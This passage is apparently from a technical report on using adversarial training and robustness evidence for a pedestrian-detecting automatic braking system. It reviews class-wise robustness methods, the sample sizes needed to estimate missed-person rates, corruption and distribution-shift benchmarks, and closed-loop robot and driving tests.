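Both remedies clearly improve accuracy on the worst class under attack. When the worst class is left out of each average, CODAT lowers robust accuracy across the other nine classes by about 2 points and clean accuracy by almost 4. ABSLD lowers robust accuracy by about 1.7 points and hardly changes clean accuracy. On unaltered images, both methods raise accuracy on the worst class by only 1 to 2 points. They therefore mainly help the security claim, and a safety team is unlikely to recover many missed people on unaltered images by using them.

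Lee and colleagues change labels in the opposite direction, giving the hardest images the softest labels so that the network doesn't memorise them. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.8% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. Both approaches can work because Zhao and colleagues adjust whole classes, while Lee and colleagues adjust single images, and many of the hardest images may be untypical or mislabelled. But the hard images in a road dataset probably include correctly labelled people who are far away or poorly lit. Softening those labels trains the network to be less confident about these people, so the developer would have to measure the effect on them separately.

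A developer can also vary the perturbation budget by class. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, do this for datasets in which some classes are rare, as people usually are in road pictures. During training, class y gets the budget

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{m}\,\varepsilon$$

where K_y is the number of images in the commonest class divided by the number in class y, and m is the average of √(log K) over all training images. The average budget therefore stays at ε, and α controls how much of it goes to the rare classes. The method also raises the budgets gradually during training. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose commonest class had 50 times as many images as its rarest, it raised average clean accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%. On an unbalanced CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy for the rarer 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3%.

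The formula needs care when there are only two classes. Suppose a tenth of the brake's training pictures show people, ε is 8/255 and α is 0.5. Pictures of people then get a budget of 44/255 and all others get 4/255. A change of 44/255 could hide a distant pedestrian, and the model would learn to report people who are no longer visible. This is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Pictures of empty roads would get only half the budget in the security claim, so an attacker might find it easier to make the car brake when nobody is there. Zhang and colleagues also found that too large an α lowers robust accuracy.

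### Auditing a finished model

A manufacturer that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it but can still check it class by class. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose an audit that needs no attacks. The assessor runs the model on images from an image generator and gives each image x with correct class y the score

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}$$

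where p_j(x) is the model's confidence in class j. The score is zero if the model is wrong and at most about 1.25 if it is right and completely confident. The assessor then averages the scores for each class and looks at the lowest average and the gap between the lowest and the highest.

Shah and colleagues audited 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and 5 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other 4. Two of the ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their weakest class, although their overall scores were well above zero.

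Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models are more unequal. In their results, these models do have a larger gap between the best and worst class, but they mostly have lower Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average. For example, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest overall score has the lowest Gini coefficient. For an assurance case, the score of the weakest class is more useful than either measure of inequality.

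They describe g(x) as a proven lower bound on the ℓ2 change that would alter the model's answer, but an assessor shouldn't rely on this for individual images. g(x) depends on a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the model's confidences. With the softmax confidences used for ImageNet, lowering the temperature changes no answers but pushes g(x) towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image, even one right next to the decision boundary.

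Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that best matches the ranking of models by clean accuracy, because they assume that more robust models are also more accurate. That may hold among published robust models, but adversarial training usually makes a single network more robust and less accurate, so the audit is a poor way to compare an ordinary model with its robust version. An assessor can use the audit to decide which class to attack first, but the robust accuracy in the assurance case has to be measured with those attacks.

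### From classes to hazards

Confusing two benchmark classes does not always create a hazard. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women, and Benz and colleagues found that a network confuses these classes with each other far more often than with reptiles. An automatic braking system that mistakes a man for a woman still stops the car, so a high error rate on "man" might be harmless. Before testing, the safety team has to decide which confusions lead to which hazard and then count only those.

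The brake has two such confusions. Suppose the team tests both models on the same 1,000 ordinary pictures, 100 of which show people. These numbers are invented but match the accuracies used so far.

| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 pictures | 20 | 50 |
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Missed people, out of 100 | 2 (2%) | 14 (14%) |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 18 (2%) | 36 (4%) |

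Clean accuracy falls by 3 points, while the share of people the system misses rises from 2% to 14%. The robust model would still meet a requirement of at least 95% clean accuracy, even though it misses seven times as many people. A different robust model with the same clean accuracy might miss 1 person and raise 49 false alarms, which would reduce the first hazard and increase the second. Weighing the two hazards is a matter for a decision model, but it requires a separate rate for each.

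Even the missed-person rate is an average. The 14 people might all be pedestrians at night, in which case a system that is adequate by day could be useless after dark. The team should report the rate by distance and lighting, and for groups such as children and wheelchair users.

### How many pictures of people a test needs

Each of these rates is based on fewer pictures than the overall accuracy. With 50 errors in 1,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the robust model's clean accuracy runs from 93.5% to 96.3%. With 14 misses in 100 pictures of people, the interval for its missed-person rate runs from 7.9% to 22.4%. The ordinary model's 2 misses give an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. The test is large enough to show that the robust model misses more people, but too small to measure its missed-person rate precisely.

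Benchmark results have the same weakness. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so CODAT's 32.3% on its worst class has a margin of error of about 3 points. The improvement over 18.8% is real, but CODAT's 1.4-point lead over the next best method tested could be chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so CODAT's increase in robust accuracy on the worst class, from 1% to 2%, is a difference of one image. GF-Score has a margin of 0.069 with 1,000 images per class, and 7 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models scored less than that on their weakest class.

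Supporting a low missed-person rate takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 independent pictures of people with no misses. If people appear in a tenth of pictures, the team would have to collect about 30,000 at random. If the claim has to hold separately for pedestrians at night, and they make up a twentieth of the people, the team would have to collect about 600,000.

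The team can avoid most of this by deliberately collecting pictures of people at night, because the missed-person rate depends only on pictures that contain people. It then has to reweight the results before calculating overall accuracy, since the mix of pictures in the test set no longer matches the mix on the road. It should also choose the groups before looking at the results. If it calculates a 95% interval for each of 20 groups, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 64%, assuming the groups are independent.

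Counting video frames overstates the size of a test. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 pictures of one pedestrian in ten seconds, but a model that misses her because her coat blends into a dark hedge will probably miss her in most of them. The effective sample size for the missed-person rate is therefore closer to the number of different people than to the number of frames.

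## Tests of robust models on noise, weather and changed data

A robust model keeps its answer under the worst small change that an attacker can find. In experiments, this robustness carries over to only some of the bad conditions a model may face, which include fog, snow and sensor noise. A manufacturer could therefore use attack tests as evidence for the safety claim in some of these conditions but not in others.

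Robust accuracy at the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees nothing about larger changes, and noise, blur and colour changes can be much larger. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies random noise, motion blur and stronger colours to a photograph of a rose hip. Each change has an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, 30 times that budget, yet people can still recognise the fruit.

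### How the tests work

A corruption benchmark applies artificial damage to an existing test set and keeps the original labels. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), and four more types for tuning. Each type comes in five severities, so a model must classify 75 damaged versions of every test image.

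Researchers test natural shifts with unaltered photographs from a different source. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and CINIC-10 includes ImageNet pictures of the same classes. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, angles and rotations. These photographs are more realistic than simulated fog, but they differ from the training data in several ways at once, which makes the cause of an error harder to identify.

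### Fine-grained noise and fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the mixed results in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry edges and grain. Fog and low contrast mainly affect the low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs have little high-frequency content, so at high frequencies the noise is much stronger than the image content.

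The researchers added waves of different frequencies to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one wave at a time, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The ordinary model was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The robust model was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added stronger random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the robust one. Adversarial training apparently teaches a model to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns.

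The table gives their accuracies for each corruption, averaged over the five severities.

| Family | Corruption | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Noise | Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Noise | Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Blur | Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Blur | Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
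| Blur | Zoom blur | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Blur | Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Weather | Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Weather | Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Weather | Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Digital | JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| Digital | Elastic distortion | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Digital | Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |

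The robust model does better than the ordinary model on eight corruptions and worse on seven. Its average accuracy on the three kinds of noise is 77.8%, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary model. On the three kinds of weather it is 80.8%, compared with 90.0%.

Some of the robust model's loss in bad weather reflects its lower clean accuracy. On clean images, it is 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. The gap is smaller under snow, brightness changes and low contrast, and grows only under fog, to 17 points. These figures therefore support the frequency account for fog but not for low contrast. However, an earlier experiment that Yin and colleagues cite found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast setting.

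Fog also brings the classes closer together, so the difference between a pedestrian and the road may shrink to less than 8/255, the size of change that adversarial training trained the model to be insensitive to.

The overall ranking of the two models depends on how the results are summarised. Adversarial training raises average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%. Another common summary, the mean corruption error, divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error on the same corruption and averages the ratios. The robust model scores 1.08, 8% worse than the ordinary model, mainly because it makes 2.7 times as many errors in fog and 2.6 times as many under brightness changes. Neither summary suits a safety claim, because both give glass blur and fog the same weight, regardless of how often the car encounters each.

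A developer can't work out from the frequency account how to fix the problem with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain little information there, but that it needs the low ones. Training on more varied images with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of image transformations, worked better. The resulting model beat the ordinary one on 14 of the 15 corruptions and reached 94.6% in fog, with a clean accuracy of 96.9%. AutoAugment is therefore a better option than adversarial training for a developer who only wants resistance to corruption.

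Later papers accept the claim about high-frequency corruption more readily than the claim about low-frequency corruption. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a second group, Tsuzuku and Sato, also found in 2019 that robust models are sensitive to low-frequency noise. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes the gains against high-frequency corruption as established, but calls robustness to fog, haze and low contrast "less obvious".

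### Accuracy and relative drop

Wang and colleagues, in their sparse fine-tuning study of October 2026, tested the ViT-B network before and after standard adversarial training on three corruption benchmarks. The relative drop is the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

| Benchmark | Ordinary model: clean / corrupted | Relative drop | Robust model: clean / corrupted | Relative drop |
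|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 96.3% / 86.8% | 9.8% | 85.0% / 76.2% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 86.1% / 68.5% | 20.4% | 64.1% / 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 80.9% / 51.8% | 36.0% | 58.8% / 28.0% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the robust model is almost 16 percentage points less accurate on corrupted images, although its relative drop in accuracy is smaller. A developer could present the smaller drop as greater resistance to bad conditions, but a model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. In the extreme case, a braking classifier that always outputs "no person ahead" has no relative drop in any weather. A safety claim concerns errors on the road, so the assurance case needs the absolute error rate in each condition.

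The same study compares its own method, SAFT, with standard adversarial training on these benchmarks, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. SAFT has a smaller relative drop on three of the five test sets but lower accuracy on all five.

On CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary ViT-B beats the robust one by almost 11 points on average, whereas Yin and colleagues found the robust model ahead by almost 4. Much of the difference is probably due to the strength of the ordinary models. The ordinary ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet and classified 86.8% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary network in Yin and colleagues' 2019 study. An improvement over a weak ordinary model is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training will help a manufacturer that already has a strong one.

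Higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably go with higher accuracy on corrupted images either. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The methods ranked in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones, but in a different order under AutoAttack. TRADES, for example, did better than standard adversarial training under attack (49.0% against 48.2%) but worse on corrupted images (73.8% against 76.2%). The five robust accuracies lie within two percentage points of each other, so the comparison can't rule out a link across a wider range.

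The sparse fine-tuning study reports results on natural shifts only for robust models. With standard adversarial training, accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original test set to 72.8% on CIFAR-10.1 and about 60.1% on CINIC-10. Without the ordinary model's results, it is unclear whether adversarial training made these drops larger or smaller.

### Reliance on backgrounds

A model can also fail on clear pictures if it has learned to rely on the background. Suppose most pedestrians in the training data are standing near a crossing. The person's outline is a core feature because it determines the label, while the crossing is a spurious feature because it only tends to appear with pedestrians. A model that uses both may miss someone walking along a road without a crossing.

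Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can increase this reliance. They analyse linear regression on normally distributed features and prove that the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where σ_θ² is the average squared error on clean inputs, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖_q is the size of the model's weights, in a norm that depends on the attacker's. For an ℓ2 attack it is the ℓ2 norm, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights. The larger this term, the more damage an attacker can do with a given budget.

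Suppose, for example, that the correct answer equals a core feature with variance 1, and that a spurious feature is almost identical to it in the training data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, while one with weights (0.5, 0.5) uses both. They predict equally well on clean inputs, but the first model's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and the second's have a norm of 0.71, so adversarial training pushes the model toward the second set. If the two features become unrelated in a new setting but keep the same variance, the first model's average squared error stays at zero, while the second's rises to 0.5.

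For an ℓ∞ attack, both sets of weights have size 1, so using the spurious feature does not reduce the damage. Using it helps again if the feature varies on a larger scale, because a smaller weight then has the same effect on the prediction. If the feature's values are three times as large, for example, a third of the weight is enough.

To see whether this happens in image classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 robust ImageNet models, ten for each norm, at five budgets. One test used ImageNet-9, whose pictures show objects on new backgrounds, to compare accuracy when the background came from a picture of the same class with accuracy when it came from a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than the ordinary models did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. At the largest ℓ2 budget, the relative drop was 18.9% for a robust ResNet-50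 and 9.7% for the ordinary version.

The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show water birds on water or land birds on land. When the researchers reversed the backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary models. The robust models also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict, but not on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark for ImageNet. The researchers conclude that the extra loss appears only when a shift breaks the link between an object and its usual surroundings. However, their ImageNet-C tests covered only noise, blur and digital damage, not weather, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the extra loss in fog that Yin and colleagues measured.

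A spurious feature can also raise a model's measured robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green depending on their class and trained ordinary models on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the models withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. If a security team attacks only images with familiar backgrounds, the robustness it measures may depend partly on those backgrounds.

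### When adversarial training reduces reliance on the background

Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) identified conditions under which altered training data makes a model rely less on a spurious feature in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They consider two classes and two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a fraction ζ (zeta) of the training data and half of the test data. The separability of a single normally distributed feature is the squared ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. The higher it is, the more easily a classifier can tell the classes apart using that feature alone.

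They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to calculate an attack on every training example, and train a second classifier on the altered data. If the spurious feature almost always agrees with the label and is easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks lower the second classifier's accuracy on the test data. If the correlation is similarly strong but the core feature is easier to separate, ℓ∞ attacks raise that accuracy. If the correlation is moderate, small ℓ∞ attacks raise accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. They find no reliable improvement from ℓ2 attacks.

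The result for strong correlations arises because an ℓ∞ attack shifts both features by the same amount. If the core feature has a mean of 3 and the spurious feature a mean of 1, a shift of 0.5 removes 17% of the core mean and 50% of the spurious mean, so the spurious feature is less useful to the second classifier. If the means are the other way round, the core feature loses the larger share.

Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data. A safety team could estimate ζ by counting how often pedestrians appear near crossings in the training images. The researchers acknowledge that separability is much harder to measure in a deep network. The team would do better to copy the ImageNet-9 test by placing the same pedestrians on different backgrounds and comparing how many each model misses.

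### Bird recordings from the field

The clearest evidence that adversarial training can help on real shifted data comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of individual birds, usually with little background noise. They tested the networks on seven collections of recordings from fixed outdoor sensors, where the sounds of several species overlap with each other and with other noise. They measured performance by class mean average precision, which is how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1.

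Their better method raised the mean score over the seven collections from 0.38 to 0.41 with one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 with another. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a collection with a lot of background noise and overlapping calls. The gain was at most 0.01 where the ordinary networks already scored 0.68. Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation between gain and difference was 0.43 for this method and 0.75 for a second one, but with only seven collections, either could be due to chance.

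The training also perturbed the networks' weights, so altered inputs alone may not explain the improvement. The networks performed better in the field but were still vulnerable to attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained them against a single-step attack with a budget of 0.1. A stronger, iterative attack with half that budget reduced every network's score for retained performance to below 1%.

### Which evidence can serve both claims

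Attack resistance counts as safety evidence for disturbances within the budget. If sensor noise never changes a colour value by more than 8/255, a model with a proven robust accuracy of 65% at that budget will get at least 65% of pictures right despite the noise. This inference is valid but of little use when the safety claim requires 98%. Accuracy under real sensor noise is probably much higher, but the safety team has to measure it.

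For stronger noise and some kinds of blur, the benchmark results are a good reason to include a robust model among the candidates, but they don't provide a failure rate for the brake. The team can't assume that the robust model will do better in fog, snow or low contrast, or against unfamiliar backgrounds. In fog, the team should expect it to do worse until the team's own tests show otherwise.

Corruption tests can't support the security claim. In the sparse fine-tuning study, the ordinary ViT-B correctly classified 77.0% of CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption severity, but its accuracy fell to zero when Wang and colleagues added an attack.

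Robust accuracy measured in good conditions doesn't hold in bad ones either. Under a 20-step attack, the robust ViT-B correctly classified 43.6% of the original CIFAR-10 images, but only 25.2% of severely corrupted images and 25.1% of CIFAR-10.1 images. On Tiny ImageNet, severe corruption reduced its accuracy under attack from 18.6% to 2.6%. An attacker can wait for fog, so the security team has to repeat its attacks in every condition the car may drive in.

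Both teams can use the same pictures for these tests. They should run the ordinary and the robust model in each condition, with and without attacks. If they distinguish clear weather, rain, fog and snow by day and by night, there are eight conditions. Showing that the missed-person rate is below one in 1,000 in every condition would take about 24,000 independent pictures of people in total, with no misses. Some of the fog pictures could be simulated, but the safety team would first have to compare the model's errors in simulated and real fog.

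## Closed-loop tests on robots and simulated cars

In a moving car, the model's output affects what the camera records next. If the car brakes late in response to one image, the pedestrian is closer in the next. Tests on separate images don't capture this effect, even when they cover different weather conditions.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a steering network's error on each camera image moves the car 1 cm sideways. If the errors go left and right at random, the car is typically about 10 cm off course after 100 images. If they always go left, it is 1 m off course, although the average error size per image is the same. The camera's view of the road is then also from an angle that no human driver recorded, and this distribution shift, caused by the network's own errors, will probably make its next errors larger.

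In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared driving systems' published results on recorded data (open-loop) with their results in the CARLA driving simulator (closed-loop). Across seven systems, the rank correlation between path error (the distance between the planned and recorded paths) and driving score in the simulator was only −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The system with the smallest path error had the second-lowest driving score.

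An open-loop score that also counts collisions, road departures and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. Its collision component alone reached 0.45. The system with the best collision record on recorded data came fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly. An assessor should therefore check what a driving score contains, because a low score can result from excessive caution.

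Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that researchers who fool a car's perception rarely test whether the car then does anything dangerous.

### Three kinds of error in a controller

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested robust networks on a physical robot with four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. One network classifies the operator's gestures as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Once enabled, the robot follows the operator at about one metre, using a second network that takes 541 distances from the laser scanner and chooses one of seven commands, three of which move the robot forward.

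They distinguish three kinds of error by where the loss exceeds a threshold η:

- A transient error affects a single input, while all other inputs within a small distance of it have a loss below η.
- A systematic error affects every input.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, where the average loss is above η, while the average elsewhere is below it.

For the braking system, a transient error might be one missed detection in a run of correct ones. A systematic error might be a distance estimate that is always too long, and a conditional error might be a failure to detect people who stand beside parked vans.

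Suppose a car uses the invented robust model, which misses 14% of pictures of people, and hits someone only after three misses in a row. Such a run happens for about one person in 360 if the misses are transient and independent, but for one in seven if the model misses the same 14% of people every time.

### Training over whole safety domains

Adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training example. Lechner and colleagues extend it to larger regions, called safety domains, each with a required output:

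$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i}L(\theta,x,z_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, D_i is a safety domain and z_i is its required output. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If each D_i contains everything within ε of a training example and z_i is that example's label, the second term is the adversarial training loss.

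For the robot, one domain contains every scan in which three neighbouring laser rays measure less than 20 cm and all the others measure at most 3 m. The network must not choose a forward command for any of these scans. To prove that it never does, interval bound propagation takes the whole range of each distance and calculates a range that must contain each of the network's outputs. The worst case calculated this way is always at least as bad as the true one.

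Training continues until the highest loss in any domain is at most a chosen limit δ. The theorem is that the network then does at least as well inside the domains as outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid x\in D\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid x\notin D\big]$$

where D is all the safety domains together. Every input in D has a loss of at most δ, so the average there is at most δ too. Lechner and colleagues assume that the loss on the training examples is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower. The average over all inputs is then at least δ, which is possible only if the average outside D is at least δ.

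The proof depends on the assumption about the training loss. If the network's loss on its ordinary training examples is below δ, the theorem doesn't apply. A developer can check this by comparing the loss with δ at the end of training. A strict safety limit makes the assumption easier to meet.

The theorem also compares two sets of inputs for the same network. It doesn't show that an ordinary network would do better outside the domains, so the evidence of harm has to come from the robot tests.

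### Results on the physical robot

The researchers tested each network in seven scenarios, such as following the operator through a gate or recognising gestures against direct sunlight. Budgets for the gesture network are in the ℓ∞ norm. Higher safety levels for the network that follows the operator mean stricter domains. Level 2, for example, forbids forward commands when any ray is short.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy on separate inputs | Result on the robot |
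|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | ε = 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | ε = 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios passed |
| Following | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Following | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Following | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At a budget of 1/255, the gesture network made more than four times as many errors on images, but the robot did no worse. The researchers counted only misreadings that changed the robot's mode, so a false "enable" did not count if the robot was already enabled. The counts are also so small that two observed errors are compatible with a true average between 0.2 and 7.

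At 2/255, errors appeared in all seven scenarios. Lechner and colleagues take this as a sign of transient errors, but it is weak evidence because their definition of a transient error requires the network to classify neighbouring inputs correctly. The network had also hardly learned its task, possibly because the researchers retrained only its last few layers. Its accuracy on altered training images was 32.5%, about what guessing among three gestures would give.

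The person-following network's errors fit the description of conditional errors better. The level 1 and 2 networks failed only while the robot was moving forward, close to the border of the safety domains, and the stricter levels also failed in every scenario where level 1 failed. At level 3, the network seems to have learned never to drive forward, which preserves the safety guarantee but leaves the robot unable to follow anyone. The training scans are spread evenly over the seven commands, so a network that never chose the three forward ones could be right on at most 57.1% of them. The level 3 network scored 57.3%.

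The scenarios included no attacks, so they measure only how much the protection impaired normal driving. The protection did have a benefit, because an attacker could make the ordinary following network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead, but the networks with safety domains were immune. Failing a scenario meant only that the robot had manoeuvred incorrectly, which is not always dangerous.

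### The follow-up with 456 models

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer training methods and larger networks would change this conclusion. They trained 456 models for three tasks, and only the driving task was closed-loop.

The driving networks estimated the road's curvature from camera images and steered a car in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives. The researchers trained a small convolutional network, three variants of it and a transformer, at budgets from 0 to 8 colour steps. For each model and budget, they ran 400 simulations, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training footage came only from summer and winter. They counted a run as a crash if the car left the road.

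Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger budgets, no network could drive safely, although the largest convolutional network and the transformer did best. No adversarially trained network drove reliably in autumn or at night, and performance fell most in autumn. This agrees with the benchmark results on fog and unfamiliar backgrounds, but here the errors sent the car off the road. Smoother activation functions, which had improved robustness on image benchmarks, made the driving worse.

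These runs are strong evidence against heavy adversarial training for this steering task. They are weaker evidence that the ordinary networks are safe, because 200 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 1.5%.

For gesture recognition, the researchers measured clean accuracy on 459 new images they collected, and robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on images from the original collection. Robust accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy because the two columns use different images. Each figure is an average over five training runs. Weight perturbation means that training also disturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction, to find weights that still work after small changes.

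| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, ε = 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Small, ε = 4/255 | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8/255 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8/255 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

ResNet50 lost 25 points of clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The last row is an exception to the overall result. With weight perturbation, the robust ViT-Large scored 3 points higher on clean images than the ordinary version, though results varied by about as much between training runs. The ordinary ViT-Large probably overfitted, because it has 304 million weights and was trained on fewer than 2,000 images. Adversarial training may have limited the overfitting.

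A developer who doesn't need robustness would choose the ordinary ViT-Small, which makes about 27 mistakes on the 459 images, while the robust ViT-Large makes about 51. Whether 51 is acceptable depends on a threshold that the study gives as 90% in one place and 80% in another. The 2021 robot tests don't show whether it is acceptable, because the robot worked well with 92.8% accuracy and badly with 71.9%, and nobody tested anything in between. Nobody tested the robust ViT-Large on the robot either.

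The third task repeated the safety-domain training with networks of up to 5.7 million weights. Ordinary versions reached about 85% accuracy. The best network with a safety guarantee reached 78.7%, below the 80% that Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for the robot. The shortfall is small, and the threshold is again based on few robot tests, in which 84.7% accuracy was enough for all seven scenarios and 76.8% was not.

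They conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The gesture results don't support that as a general statement, because ResNet50 gained about 75 points of robust accuracy and lost 25 points of clean accuracy. The driving runs do show that, when there was no attacker, the car was safest with ordinary training.

### Newer tests on driving models

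*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closest to repeating the driving experiment with modern systems. It applies adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images. On recorded data without an attack, the training raised the average path error from 1.08 to 1.28 m for UniAD and from 0.73 to 1.08 m for VAD.

In CARLA, an attack lowered the ordinary UniAD's driving score from 39.4 to 37.9, and the robust version scored 38.9 under attack. The ordinary VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. Its robust version scored 35.4 under attack in the results table but 26.9 in the text. The researchers give no closed-loop score for either robust model without an attack, so the experiment can't confirm or overturn the earlier conclusion about ordinary driving. The larger path errors can't substitute for those scores, because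 such errors predict driving scores poorly.

A retrained version of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, may show a conditional error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained the system's distance estimator on a mixture of attacks and tested it on recorded video. For cars within 20 m, the average error under a strong attack fell from 34.5 to 5.8 m. But for cars 60 to 80 m away, mild random noise produced an average error of −43 m, compared with 0.14 m before retraining. A car acting on this estimate might brake hard for a vehicle still far away. The other attacks caused errors of less than 2 m at that range, so the result needs repeating.

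Chen and colleagues also tried cleaning each picture with an image generator before passing it to the estimator. This reduced the close-range error to 5.0 m without retraining, but took one to two seconds per picture. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 to 28 m in that time. An open-loop accuracy figure would not reveal this delay, and adversarial training does not add it.

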